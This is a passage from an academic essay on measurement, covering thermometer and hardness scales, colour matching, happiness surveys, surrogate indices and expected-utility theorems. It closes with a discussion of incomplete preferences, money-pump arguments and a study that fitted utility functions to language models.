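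Regnault's test checks reliability, so it can disqualify an instrument but cannot prove one accurate. A set of thermometers could agree perfectly while their degrees grew steadily larger towards the top of the scale. If alcohol thermometers had also passed, the test would have provided no basis for choosing between alcohol and air.

### Kelvin's absolute scale

In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, complained that even the air scale was strictly "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference", because it depended on one particular substance. He found a solution in Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, which produce work by letting heat pass from a hot body to a cold one. Carnot had argued that the work a perfect engine gets from a unit of heat depends only on the two temperatures, whether the engine runs on steam or on air.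 Thomson therefore proposed to call two degrees equal if a unit of heat passing down through each would yield the same work.

Thomson soon had to revise the proposal because James Joule's experiments showed that an engine converts some of its heat into work, whereas Carnot had assumed that all of it reaches the cold body. In 1854 Thomson defined the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of the heat a perfect engine takes in to the heat it gives out. If the engine takes 400 units from the boiler and passes 300 to the condenser, the boiler's temperature is four-thirds of the condenser's. This gave temperature a true zero and so a ratio scale. On that scale, water at 60 degrees Celsius (333 kelvin) is about 10% hotter than water at 30 (303 kelvin).

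The two definitions differ on which intervals are equal. By the 1848 rule, the step from 100 to 200 kelvin is as large as the step from 200 to 400. Both scales preserve the order and neither depends on a particular substance, so the facts alone did not determine the choice. Physicists kept the later scale partly because it fits gas thermometers and makes the laws simple. Tal (2013) recounts in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* that Ernst Mach went further, holding that there is no fact about which fluid expands more evenly until we choose a standard by convention. Tal objects that this neglects how much experiments constrain the choice, and Regnault's failed mercury thermometers are a good example.

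Nobody could build a perfect engine, so Thomson and Joule estimated how far real gases depart from the ideal and used the estimate to correct gas thermometers. Chang calls this epistemic iteration. Investigators start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to learn more, and then correct the standard. To find the temperature at which mercury freezes, Cavendish had to assume that it kept contracting regularly down to that point. Claude Pouillet later found that an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and an electrical one all gave about −40 degrees Celsius. Each relied on a different assumption, so a shared mistake is unlikely to explain their agreement.

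### Hardness

The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which scratches which. In the 1920s engineers at the British firm Vickers began pressing a diamond pyramid into a surface with a known force and dividing the force by the area of the dent to get a hardness number. If the same force leaves a dent of half the area, the number doubles, which makes this a ratio scale. Dent tests also show how uneven the Mohs steps are. Diamond, at 10, is further above corundum, at 9, than corundum is above talc, at 1.

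It is less clear whether scratching and denting measure the same attribute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Brian Ellis proposed that two procedures measure the same quantity if they always produce the same order under the same conditions. Scratch and dent tests rank the minerals on Mohs's list in largely the same order. But a rebound test, which measures how high a small dropped hammer bounces, can rank rubber above mild steel, although steel is much harder to dent. By Ellis's rule, "hardness" therefore names at least two quantities.

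Hardness can be measured on a ratio scale using evidence from dents, but the measured property is not quite what people previously meant by the word. Engineers can accept this because they can say which property a gear or a floor tile needs. When we substitute a measurable property for a good, we can lose the thing we wanted. A hospital that replaces "kind nursing" with "minutes at the bedside" also gets a ratio scale, but a nurse can spend an hour at the bedside without being kind.

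### Colour

Experimenters measured colour by asking people only whether two lights looked the same. In a matching experiment, an observer looks at a disc with a test light in one half and a mixture of three lights of fixed colour, usually red, green and blue, in the other. The observer adjusts the strengths of the three lights until the halves look identical. A person with normal colour vision can match any test light this way, though for some the observer must add one of the three lights to the test side instead, which counts as a negative amount.

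In 1853 the German mathematician Hermann Grassmann stated laws for such matches. The most important is that matches add. Suppose 2 units of red and 1 of green match a light P, while 1 of red, 3 of green and 2 of blue match a light Q. If we shine P and Q on the same spot, 3 of red, 4 of green and 2 of blue should match the result. Lights can therefore be joined much as rods can, but each light needs three numbers. In 1931 the International Commission on Illumination (CIE, from its French name) used matches by 17 British observers to define a standard observer, which gives a rule for converting the spectrum of any light into three coordinates.

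Three coordinates, for red, green and blue, do not put colours in order. If one light contains more red and another contains more green and blue, neither has more colour than the other. We can rank lights by brightness alone, but that ignores whether they are red or blue. Colour has been measured about as well as anyone could wish, yet "more colour" still has no scale, not even an ordinal one, and better evidence would not supply one.

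The coordinates have limits even as a description of what people see. They predict which lights match, but not how different two unmatched lights look. In 1942 David MacAdam found that the smallest visible change in colour covers a much greater distance in the green part of the CIE diagram than in the blue. A grey patch also looks lighter on a black background than on a white one, although its coordinates are the same.

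Colour is described by three numbers, much as Alexandrova pictures well-being as a table of indicators, one for each dimension. Researchers can test whether three numbers are enough for colour by looking for two lights that share all three but look different under the same conditions. They have no comparable way to check that a list of well-being indicators is complete.

### What past successes can prove

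The appeal to history draws on a biased sample. People write books about the thermometer because it worked, while failed attempts at measurement tend to be forgotten. As Michell replies to the optimists, temperature turning out to be quantitative does not show that everything that comes in degrees will.

Some attempts to measure human qualities have failed. In 1725 the philosopher Francis Hutcheson proposed a moral algebra in which the good a person does equals their benevolence multiplied by their ability. Benevolence is therefore the good done divided by ability, so someone who does 2 units of good out of a possible 4 is more benevolent than someone who does 10 out of a possible 100. Hutcheson had no procedure for finding any of these numbers, and he dropped the formulas from a later edition. Larroulet Philippi notes that Thomas Reid attacked them on grounds much like those that critics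 later used against Fechner. Nineteenth-century phrenologists did have a procedure, which was to feel the bumps on people's skulls and score several dozen faculties, including benevolence. Many people paid for these readings, but the shape of the skull has nothing to do with benevolence.

A bad procedure can fail to measure a measurable attribute, so these failures do not prove that benevolence is unmeasurable in principle. In 1782 the potter Josiah Wedgwood began measuring the heat of furnaces by how much small pieces of clay shrank in them. Converted to Fahrenheit, his scale put the melting point of cast iron at nearly 18,000 degrees, but the true figure is below 3,000. NYU lists the alternatives, which included melting ice, the expansion of platinum and air thermometers made of precious metal. Each relied on an unproved assumption, but they agreed with one another far better than with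 the clay, and investigators abandoned Wedgwood's scale but kept trying to measure furnace temperatures.

Investigators could correct a scale like Wedgwood's because stable laws link temperature to many other things. If one method of measuring temperature is wrong, its results conflict with those of other methods. Few human attributes have such laws yet, and a researcher who revises a questionnaire often has only other questionnaires to compare it with.

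Physicists were also free to overrule ordinary experience. Black observed that metals, stones, feathers and wool left together in an unheated room all come to the same temperature, although the metal feels much colder than the wool. We now say that touch is misleading here. A researcher is less clearly entitled to tell a person who feels wretched that the instrument shows otherwise. Tal doubts that questionnaires about well-being can be developed in the way the thermometer was, partly because deciding what they ought to measure is an ethical question as well as a technical one.

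Finally, the mercury in a thermometer expands the same way whatever reading people want and however much depends on it. A child who hopes to stay home from school can hold a thermometer against a lamp, but anyone can detect the trick with a second thermometer. A test score can change its meaning as soon as someone's pay depends on it, as happened when the teacher in Greenville handed out the answers. Regnault's kind of check may not catch this, because if every school cheats to the same extent, their scores will still agree. An unannounced test might reveal what the pupils know, but researchers may have to establish the link between score and learning again each time people find out what the score is for.

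## Whether happiness scales measure how well lives go

Survey questions about happiness typically ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10. Such questions can have three faults that early thermometers also had. The step from 4 to 5 may be larger than the step from 7 to 8. Two equally satisfied people may choose different numbers. And the answer may reflect something other than how well the person's life is going. Each fault can occur without the others, and different evidence bears on each. These faults matter in practice because the UK Treasury now tells officials how to use such surveys in cost-benefit calculations.

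### Equal steps

Suppose a survey offers three answers, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Everyone in group A answers 2. In group B, 60% answer 1 and 40% answer 3. Group A has the higher average, 2.0 against 1.8. But if the numbers only rank the answers, we can relabel the top answer as 5. Group A still averages 2.0, while group B now averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5, or 2.6. Group B has the higher average whenever the top label is above 3.5. Group A is therefore happier on average only if the step in happiness from the middle answer to the top one is less than one and a half times the step from the bottom to the middle.

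The ranking can reverse because group B has more people at both ends. If it had more at the bottom and no more at the top, group A would have the higher average under every labelling. *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) gives a real example. As US income per head rose between 1973 and 2006, the shares of Americans who called themselves "very happy" and "not too happy" both fell. With labels 1, 2 and 3, average happiness fell slightly. It rises instead if the gap between the bottom two labels is more than 2.11 times the gap between the top two, though no labelling makes the rise statistically significant.

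Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that survey data can almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. Two people who both answer "very happy" may differ greatly, and the survey does not record by how much, so even a group that leads at every point of the scale could have the lower average. Economists often assume that happiness in each group follows a bell curve. Even then, the ranking holds under every rescaling that preserves people's order only if both curves have the same spread. Suppose group A has mean 1 and variance 1, and group B has mean 0.8 and variance 2. If true happiness is the exponential of these numbers, everyone stays in the same order, but each group's average becomes e to the power of its mean plus half its variance, which is about 4.5 for A and 6.0 for B. Bond and Lang examined nine prominent areas of happiness research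 and reversed the standard results in all of them with transformations they considered plausible.

How plausible a transformation is depends on how people use the scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, use a number, C, to measure how unevenly the labels are spaced. They divide the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring labels by the largest standard deviation possible on a scale with that many answers. C is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. In the example of groups A and B, the labels 1, 2 and 5 have a C of 0.5, and the break-even labels 1, 2 and 3.5 have a C of 0.2.

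In April 2026, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The respondents then moved markers along a line to show how far apart they had taken the eleven answers to be. The average C was between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on the corrections for careless answers. About 36% said they had meant the gaps to be equal, and very few had a C above 0.5. People may space the markers more evenly than they had used the scale a minute earlier, so Kaiser and Lepinteur also asked people to rate their own height from 0 to 10 and then state it. The spacing of those answers gave a C of about 0.14, but this is evidence about happiness scales only if people use both scales in the same way.

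They then reanalysed 73 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals, containing more than 28,000 estimated effects. About 60% of the effects can change sign if we allow any relabelling that preserves order, and about 25% can if we allow only relabellings as uneven as the average respondent's. Most of these effects belong to control variables that the papers never discuss. Among the effects on which the papers base their conclusions, almost none that were significant at the 5% level change sign under a plausible relabelling. However, about 85% of those with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 can lose significance.

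The sizes of effects also depend on the labelling, even where their signs are secure. Stretching the lower steps of a scale magnifies the effect of anything that mainly moves people among the low answers. In nine studies that include both unemployment and household income, unemployment lowers satisfaction by between 2 and 5 times as much as a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income raises it, depending on the labelling. To make up for unemployment, a household's income would have to be about 7 times as high at the lower ratio and about 150 times as high at the upper one.

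The range is narrower within a single large survey. If the steps on the scale are equal, US data from 1.2 million people imply that someone on the median income of $54,000 would need an extra $226,000 a year to offset being unemployed. Under relabellings with a C of 0.2, the figure ranges from $186,000 to $312,000.

An official choosing between programmes needs such ratios. Suppose the same budget could either keep 10 people in work or raise the incomes of 100 people by 35%, which is 0.3 on the logarithmic scale. The income programme is worth 100 × 0.3, or 30 units. The jobs programme is worth 20 units if the ratio is 2 and 50 units if it is 5. Both programmes certainly help, but the official cannot tell from the survey which one helps more.

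All these calculations assume that satisfaction comes in amounts. Plant (2020), in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, lists this as the first of four conditions for comparing answers as amounts, and explains them with measuring sticks. There has to be a stick, it has to be straight, it has to stay the same length over time, and everyone's stick has to be equally long. Plant relies on introspection for the first condition, arguing that it makes sense to say a bath of sulphuric acid would feel at least twice as bad as a stubbed toe. Von Kries denied that such statements make sense, and Michell argued that some orders have no comparable differences. Evidence about how people place markers on a line doesn't answer either objection. A conjoint test like the one for loudness would be better evidence.

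Plant has a stronger case that the steps on the scale are roughly equal. People who answer a survey want others to understand them, and equal steps are the obvious convention to settle on without discussion. Researchers have also found indirect evidence. When they asked people about their feelings twice, a week apart, the answers changed by about the same amount at every level of happiness. If each step stood for twice as much happiness as the one below it, the moods of people who answer 8 would have to swing 32 times as widely as those of people who answer 3, which is hard to believe. However, a doubling scale with eleven answers has a C of about 0.5, so this argument rules out only extremely uneven steps.

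The steps between answers therefore seem equal enough to show whether something raises or lowers reported satisfaction, provided the estimate is precise and satisfaction is a quantity at all, but they are not equal enough to determine exchange rates between goods. More research on how people space the answers could narrow the range of possible rates, so this part of the problem looks hard rather than impossible.

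### The same answer from different people

Even if the steps on each person's scale are equal, people may use their scales differently. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, look for these differences with calibration questions, which are designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. Suppose Lea rates two things 4 and 8, while Max rates the same two things 5 and 7. Max seems to keep all ratings closer to the middle, so a rise from 6 to 7 in Max's life satisfaction would equal a rise from 6 to 8 in Lea's. According to The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, the method estimates two numbers for each person, one for where they centre the scale and one for how widely they spread their answers.

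Random differences in how people use the scale would average out in a large sample. But among about 3,350 online workers, Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences that were correlated with demographic characteristics, so a comparison between age groups, for example, could partly reflect how each group uses numbers. Correcting for this with calibration items assumes that people use the scale the same way when they rate their lives. Kaiser's review in The Unjournal's *Evaluation package* called the work a major innovation but asked for more diverse and reliable samples. Prati and Senik (2026) also work on this problem, and Kaiser and Lepinteur suggest combining such corrections with their own analysis of unequal steps on the scale.

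Barrington-Leigh (2024), in *The econometrics of happiness*, finds that many respondents, especially those with little education, choose only among 0, 5 and 10 on the 0-to-10 scale. This makes even the ranking of respondents unreliable. Someone who would otherwise say 8 rounds up to 10 and appears more satisfied than a neighbour who says 9. Assigning different numbers to the answers cannot correct this, because the people who answer 10 include some who belong below the 9s. In a fairly satisfied population, rounding up makes less educated people appear more satisfied than they are. This helps to explain the longstanding puzzle of why education seemed to add little or nothing to life satisfaction once researchers had allowed for income.

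Treating life-satisfaction answers as ordinal, so that only their order counts, does not avoid the errors that rounding causes. Barrington-Leigh (2026), in *Does life-satisfaction inequality measure societal inequality?*, estimates that rounding inflates the standard deviation of answers in 133 of 135 countries. Correcting for this barely changes how countries rank by standard deviation, because nearly all the errors are in the same direction. Ordinal measures of inequality, which theorists recommend as safer, change the most.

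Comparisons of average satisfaction between countries have larger problems. *World Happiness Report* rankings rest on one question in one survey, the Gallup World Poll. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares them with other surveys and finds striking disagreements. African countries scored on average 1.8 points higher in the World Values Survey than in the Gallup poll, although both asked about life satisfaction in nearly the same words. In the Global Flourishing Study, Egypt came near the top of 22 countries on life satisfaction but near the bottom when people were asked to place their lives on a ladder from the worst possible to the best possible. Differences in translation or culture cannot fully explain the disagreements, since the same question gives different rankings in different surveys. The factors associated with high satisfaction within a population look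 more stable.

The way a person uses the scale can also change over time. Someone who recovers from years of mild depression may discover that life can be much better than they had imagined. If they answered 7 before and 7 now, their life may have improved while their idea of the best possible life rose too. Randomly assigning people to a programme deals with lasting differences in how they use the scale, because both groups will contain a similar mix of people. It does not help if the programme itself changes how people use the scale, as therapy might.

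People's satisfaction cannot be compared from raw answers alone, even in principle, because any difference could come from their lives or from how they use the response scale. Averages of raw answers are therefore a poor basis for ranking countries, though a better one for comparing randomised groups over a few months. With calibration questions, people's satisfaction could in principle be compared on an interval scale, if satisfaction comes in amounts and people use the response scale consistently across topics.

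### Whether the answers report wellbeing

A consistent scale with equal steps could still measure the wrong thing. One check is whether the answers predict what people do. Kaiser and Lepinteur report that Kaiser and Oswald (2022) found that satisfaction with jobs, housing and health predicts later decisions to quit, and that the relation is close to a straight line, a pattern that random answers could not produce. People who rate their job 3 are more likely to leave than people who rate it 4, and the difference is about the same between people who rate it 7 and people who rate it 8.

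The straight line supports equal steps only if the chance of quitting falls evenly as true satisfaction rises, which nobody has checked independently. De Luc had the same difficulty when he tested thermometers by assuming that water takes up the same amount of heat for every degree. Prediction also cannot show that the answers track everything that makes a life go well. The woman whose husband has deceived her for years may report high satisfaction with her marriage and have no wish to leave it. Her answer predicts her behaviour accurately because both depend on what she believes.

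Whether her life is going well depends on what wellbeing is. If it consists in feelings, or in a person's own judgement of their life, her answer is evidence of it, though all the problems of scale still apply. If it also requires that her marriage be what she takes it to be, her answer misses part of it. Philosophers have argued for this kind of requirement with the example of a machine that supplies false but pleasant experiences. Plant separates the question of what wellbeing is from the question of scale, and notes that reports of happiness could express comparable amounts even if wellbeing were only a ranking of preferences.

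Satisfaction scales measure something that matters to people. For most people, satisfaction is probably a reasonable proxy for how well their lives go, since few of us are wrong about everything important. But on any view in which wellbeing depends partly on facts a person may not know, self-reports alone cannot in principle measure overall wellbeing, even on an ordinal scale.

### Wellbeing decades later

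Measuring long-run wellbeing adds the problem of delay, because officials cannot wait decades for results. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) estimate late effects from early results by combining two sets of data. One comes from an experiment that has recorded only early results, and the other from records of different people that include both early and late results. Researchers use these records to learn how early results predict the late outcome, then predict that outcome for everyone in the experiment. The estimated late effect is the difference between the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups.

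For example, suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the records of other pupils, the chance of finishing school is half a percentage point higher for each extra maths point and one percentage point higher for each extra reading point. Smaller classes are then estimated to raise the chance of finishing school by 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

The method assumes surrogacy, which means that once we know people's early results and background, knowing whether they received the treatment does not help us predict the late outcome. Smaller classes might also teach children self-control that the tests do not measure, and if that helped them finish school, the estimate would be too low. We cannot detect this mistake from the two sets of data, because neither records both the treatment and the late outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that if surrogacy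 may fail by any amount and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data are consistent with an effect of any size in either direction.

The early results must also predict the late ones in the same way in both datasets. Development Impact, a World Bank blog, describes how this assumption could fail if researchers used Mexican social security records to project the effects of job training in Guatemala.

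Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California programme that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside County, 4,405 people received the programme and 1,040 did not, and researchers followed both groups for nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate over that period by 6.4 percentage points. The surrogate index came close to this true effect, with standard errors 35% smaller, using only the first eighteen months of results from Riverside and nine years of records from three other Californian sites of the same trial. The test was somewhat easier because the nine-year average includes those first eighteen months.

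Another US training programme, for disadvantaged young people, shows how the method can fail. Participants earned less at first because they were in training instead of at work. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) reports that the standard method substantially underestimated the programme's effect on earnings in the fourth year. This is probably because low early earnings usually go with lower ability and low later earnings, so the method predicted low later earnings from a temporary drop. Early results are most likely to mislead when people in a programme give something up now for a better life later.

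Employment means much the same thing at the beginning and end of nine years, but a person who rates their satisfaction 7 at twenty and 7 at sixty may have changed both how they use the numbers and what they want from life. Calibration questions at both ages might detect the change in how they use the numbers, but would not settle whether the younger or the older person's standards should count, which is partly an ethical question. Adding up satisfaction over a lifetime would also require a scale with equal steps that stayed fixed throughout. Long-run effects on a specified outcome such as employment are only hard to measure, since waiting would reveal them, but a single total for how well a life went would require a decision about standards that waiting would not settle.

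Using early results as targets can also make them worse predictors of later results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that a surrogate index gave almost the same estimates as actual revenue over eighteen months, whereas a policy chosen to maximise revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo. A well-built index can therefore be a much better target than a crude early result, but it relies on how early and late results were related before anyone was paid for the early ones. If a government paid training providers according to employment in the first eighteen months, a provider could subsidise jobs that ended in the nineteenth month. The early figures would look like Riverside's, and the index would predict later gains that did not occur.

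## Whether consistent preferences can always be expressed as one number

Economists more often start from what people choose than from surveys that ask them to put numbers on their lives. The strongest argument that every value can be quantified is based on these choices. On this view, people who choose consistently between options with more or less friendship or dignity act as if everything had a number, even if they never say how much either is worth. The argument depends on a theorem about consistent preferences, and on the claim that people whose preferences violate the theorem's conditions will lose things they could have kept.

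### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about preferences between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. (A certain outcome is a lottery with a probability of 1.) It has four axioms:

1. Completeness. Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity. If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
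3. Independence. If the agent prefers X to Y, mixing both with the same chance of some Z does not change the preference.
4. Continuity. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four exactly when we can assign a number, called a utility, to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

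Suppose Rosa has a bad knee. She ranks full recovery above a permanent limp, and a limp above death. We set recovery at 1 and death at 0, and ask her about an operation that either cures her or kills her. If she would refuse it below a 99% chance of success and accept it above that, a limp has a utility of 0.99. Suppose the same questions give deafness a utility of 0.95. We can now predict, without asking her, how she would choose between keeping the limp and taking a drug that would leave her either fully recovered or deaf, with equal chances. Deafness is worth the same to her as a 95% chance of recovery, so the drug is worth the same as a chance of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95, or 97.5%. That is less than 99%, so she should refuse the drug and keep the limp.

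We could have set the end points at 0 and 100 instead, but once they are fixed, Rosa's answers determine every value in between. Utility is therefore on an interval scale. The method also works outside health. If Rosa has consistent preferences about gambles that involve breaking a promise to her sister, the same questions will put the promise on the same scale as the knee.

The number describes her choices, not an amount of good. Suppose that goodness does come in amounts, and that three outcomes contain 0, 25 and 100 units of it. An agent who dislikes taking risks with the good might maximise the expected square root of these amounts, which are 0, 5 and 10. She is then indifferent between the middle outcome and an even chance of the other two, so the middle outcome has a utility of 0.5, although it contains only a quarter as much good as the best one. An agent who does not mind risk would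 also be indifferent if the middle outcome contained 50 units, so we can't tell from these preferences alone how much good it contains. The theorem gives an interval scale for preferences, based on choices between lotteries, but it does not show that the good itself has quantitative structure.

Even if the number merely describes choices, it exists only if all four axioms hold. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) works out what remains of the theorem when completeness, transitivity or continuity is dropped. People who think some values cannot be measured on a common scale usually reject continuity or completeness.

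### A good that always comes first

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives an example of preferences without continuity. Someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, for a chance of the second bar. Continuity fails because it requires some gamble between two bars and death to be better than one bar for certain. Survival has lexical priority over candy for this person, who compares options by the chance of survival and considers candy only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match.

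The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that a ranking of this kind may have no utility function at all, not even one that records only order. Suppose each option is a pair of real numbers (x, y), and the agent prefers the pair with the higher x, whatever the values of y, and the pair with the higher y if the x's are equal. Suppose, for contradiction, that some function u assigns a number to every pair, with preferred pairs getting higher numbers.

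For each x, the agent prefers (x, 1) to (x, 0), so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0). The numbers between these two values form the interval for x. If x′ is greater than x, the agent prefers (x′, 0) to (x, 1), so the interval for x′ lies entirely above the interval for x. The intervals for different values of x therefore do not overlap.

Every interval, however short, contains a rational number (a fraction of whole numbers). If we pick one from each interval, every real number x gets a fraction of its own. This is impossible, because we can arrange all the fractions in a single endless list, and Georg Cantor proved that no such list can contain all the real numbers. (Given any list of decimals, we can write down one that differs from the first entry in its first digit, the second entry in its second digit, and so on, so it is nowhere on the list.) The function u therefore cannot exist.

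Debreu's proof needs x to vary continuously. If x only counts lives saved, and y is an amount of comfort from zero upwards, the single number x + y/(1 + y) ranks the options correctly, because the comfort term never reaches 1. But the proof does apply to gambles, because the chance of survival can be any real number between 0 and 1, and at each chance above zero the candy lover would rather have two bars on surviving than one. No single number can represent this person's ranking of gambles, whatever evidence we collect. Two numbers can, if we compare the chances of survival first and use the candy only to break ties, so each good may still be measurable on its own scale.

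Gustafsson tries to show that such preferences are irrational. The candy lover would give up a whole bar to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of death, and would still do so if the risk were a trillion times smaller. An exploiter could therefore collect a whole bar in exchange for almost nothing. Gustafsson concedes that this is only "almost" a case of giving something up for what one could have had for free, since the candy lover does get a little safety in return. Anyone who thinks that life comes first can accept this result. It is harder to accept that candy would almost never affect a decision, because two courses of action hardly ever carry exactly the same risk of death.

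### Preferences that need several utilities

An agent with incomplete preferences may prefer neither of two options and yet not be indifferent between them. Suppose Tess can spend a month with her brother or on an archaeological dig, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding £50 to the visit would make her prefer it. If she still prefers neither, she has what decision theorists call a preferential gap.

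A set of utility functions can represent such preferences. The agent prefers one lottery to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. Hara and colleagues credit Robert Aumann with starting this line of research in 1962, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok with proving the exact result in 2004. Two functions are enough in Tess's case, where A+ is the visit plus £50.

| | A | A+ | B |
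|---|---|---|---|
| Utility that favours family | 8 | 8.1 | 5 |
| Utility that favours discovery | 4 | 4.1 | 7 |

Both functions put A+ above A, so she prefers A+ to A. They differ on where B falls, so she ranks it neither above nor below the other two. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, drops completeness from a theory that derives both an agent's probabilities and utilities from preferences, and also gets a set of functions instead of a single one. The set is convex, meaning it includes every weighted average of its members. Including the averages doesn't change the agent's preferences, because any ranking shared by all the original functions is also shared by their averages.

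Tess has to do something with her month, but she can pick an option without ranking it above the other, so having to choose does not guarantee that her preferences are complete. Completeness also does not require her to have thought about every possible pair. Gustafsson compares it to a calculator, which can add any two numbers without storing all the sums in advance. Tess's preferences are incomplete only if she would still have no ranking after comparing the options.

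### Whether incomplete preferences can be exploited

Defenders of a single number reply that agents without one can be exploited. The classic case is an academic who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean who charges $20 for each swap can move the academic from A to C, then to B, and back to A. The academic then has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle. Decision theorists call this a money pump. Many writers on AI safety have inferred that advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility, since such systems presumably will not waste resources.

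Incomplete preferences seem to allow something similar. Tess starts with A+. Someone offers her B in exchange, and since she does not prefer A+ to B, she may accept. The same person then offers her A for B, and again she may accept. If she makes both trades, she ends up with A instead of A+ and has lost £50 for nothing.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem supports the claim that all such agents are exploitable. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects four axioms with a way of representing preferences and does not concern exploitation. The complete class theorem, which is also often cited, does concern strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes completeness. Tess's preferences also never require her to make either swap, whereas the academic prefers every new contract to the old one. Thornley suggests a rule that would protect Tess, under which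 she never takes an option worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up A+, the rule forbids her to take A, so she keeps B. Keeping B does not go against her preferences, because she does not prefer A to B.

*Let's look for coherence theorems* adds a counterexample of a different kind. A player may refuse a bet, or accept it and name a whole number. The player loses if the number matches a hidden one and wins otherwise. No number does better than refusing in every case, since any number might be the hidden one. But an expected-utility maximiser would not refuse, because whatever probabilities the player assigns to the infinitely many whole numbers, some number is so unlikely to be the hidden one that naming it is a good bet. One commenter objected that refusing still passes up free money. The player who refuses is much like the candy lover, so the example supports preferences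 without continuity and does not directly help Tess.

Gustafsson gives a more elaborate money pump for incomplete preferences. The agent owns an apple and has a preferential gap between apples and oranges that a few pennies do not close. The agent knows that it will receive four offers.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple, minus 1 penny | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Apple, minus 2 pennies | Offer 3 |
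| 3 | Orange | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Orange, minus 1 penny | Apple |

The agent reasons backwards from the last offer. At offer 4, either choice is acceptable. Refusing the orange at offer 3 therefore risks ending with an orange minus a penny and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to the orange, so a careful agent takes the orange. This makes offer 2 a choice between an apple minus 2 pennies and an orange, and again either is acceptable. Refusing offer 1 therefore risks losing 2 pennies instead of 1 and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to an apple minus a penny. The careful agent therefore accepts offer 1 and pays a penny for an apple it could have had for free by refusing all four offers.

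Thornley's rule blocks this too. An agent who has turned down an orange will not later take an orange minus a penny, and an agent who knows this about itself can safely refuse every offer. Gustafsson accepts that a binding rule like this would defeat the argument, but denies that rationality could require it. He thinks only the options still open should matter, and the orange the agent turned down is a sunk cost. If the agent does not prefer the apple at offer 4, Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in its taking the other option.

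Gustafsson may be right that nobody is required to follow the rule. But an agent who does follow it never acts against its own preferences and never pays for what it could have kept for free, so the threat of exploitation gives it no reason to complete its preferences. This also matters for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the form of independence that the theorem needs all assume completeness.

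In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that incomplete preferences lead to losses, which Wentworth had earlier denied. They treat each utility function as a subagent with a veto, and argue that the subagents would do better by bargaining. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two swaps Tess will be offered. One raises her family utility by 3 and lowers her discovery utility by 1, and the other raises her discovery utility by 3 and lowers her family utility by 1. If either function can veto a swap, she refuses both. If she commits in advance to accepting whichever she is offered, each utility rises by 1 on average. After enough bargains like this, she would behave as if she had a single utility function.

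Thornley replies that the argument works only against agents who veto swaps one at a time. Tess could compare whole plans, and both of her utility functions already favour the plan of accepting. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives theorems showing that agents with preferential gaps can avoid such losses. A critic answered that the proposal merely moves the bargaining to the start, after which the agent acts as if its preferences were complete.

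In a problem with finitely many plans, if no other plan or random mixture of plans does better on every utility function, the chosen plan maximises some weighted average of those functions. An observer could then describe Tess's behaviour with one number. But her preferences did not determine the weights, and she could just as well have followed a plan that maximises an average with different weights. The number would describe the plan she picked without showing how much she values her brother compared with archaeology.

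### Utilities fitted to language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) fitted utility functions to 23 language models. Each model was given pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and had to choose between them by replying with only "A" or "B". The researchers treated each outcome's utility as a bell curve with its own average and spread, and chose the curves that best matched how often the model picked each outcome. Consistent preferences should contain no cycles, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1%. The fitted utilities also implied rates of exchange, such as roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life in GPT-4o's case.

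The models could not answer that they had no preference, so the format imposed something close to completeness. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might have preferential gaps. They found that models sometimes picked "A" whichever outcome was listed first, and counted this as indifference, partly because the utilities then predicted other choices better. But a model with a preferential gap might also pick "A" both times if forced to answer. To distinguish a gap from indifference, an experimenter would have to improve one outcome slightly and see whether the model now reliably picks it.

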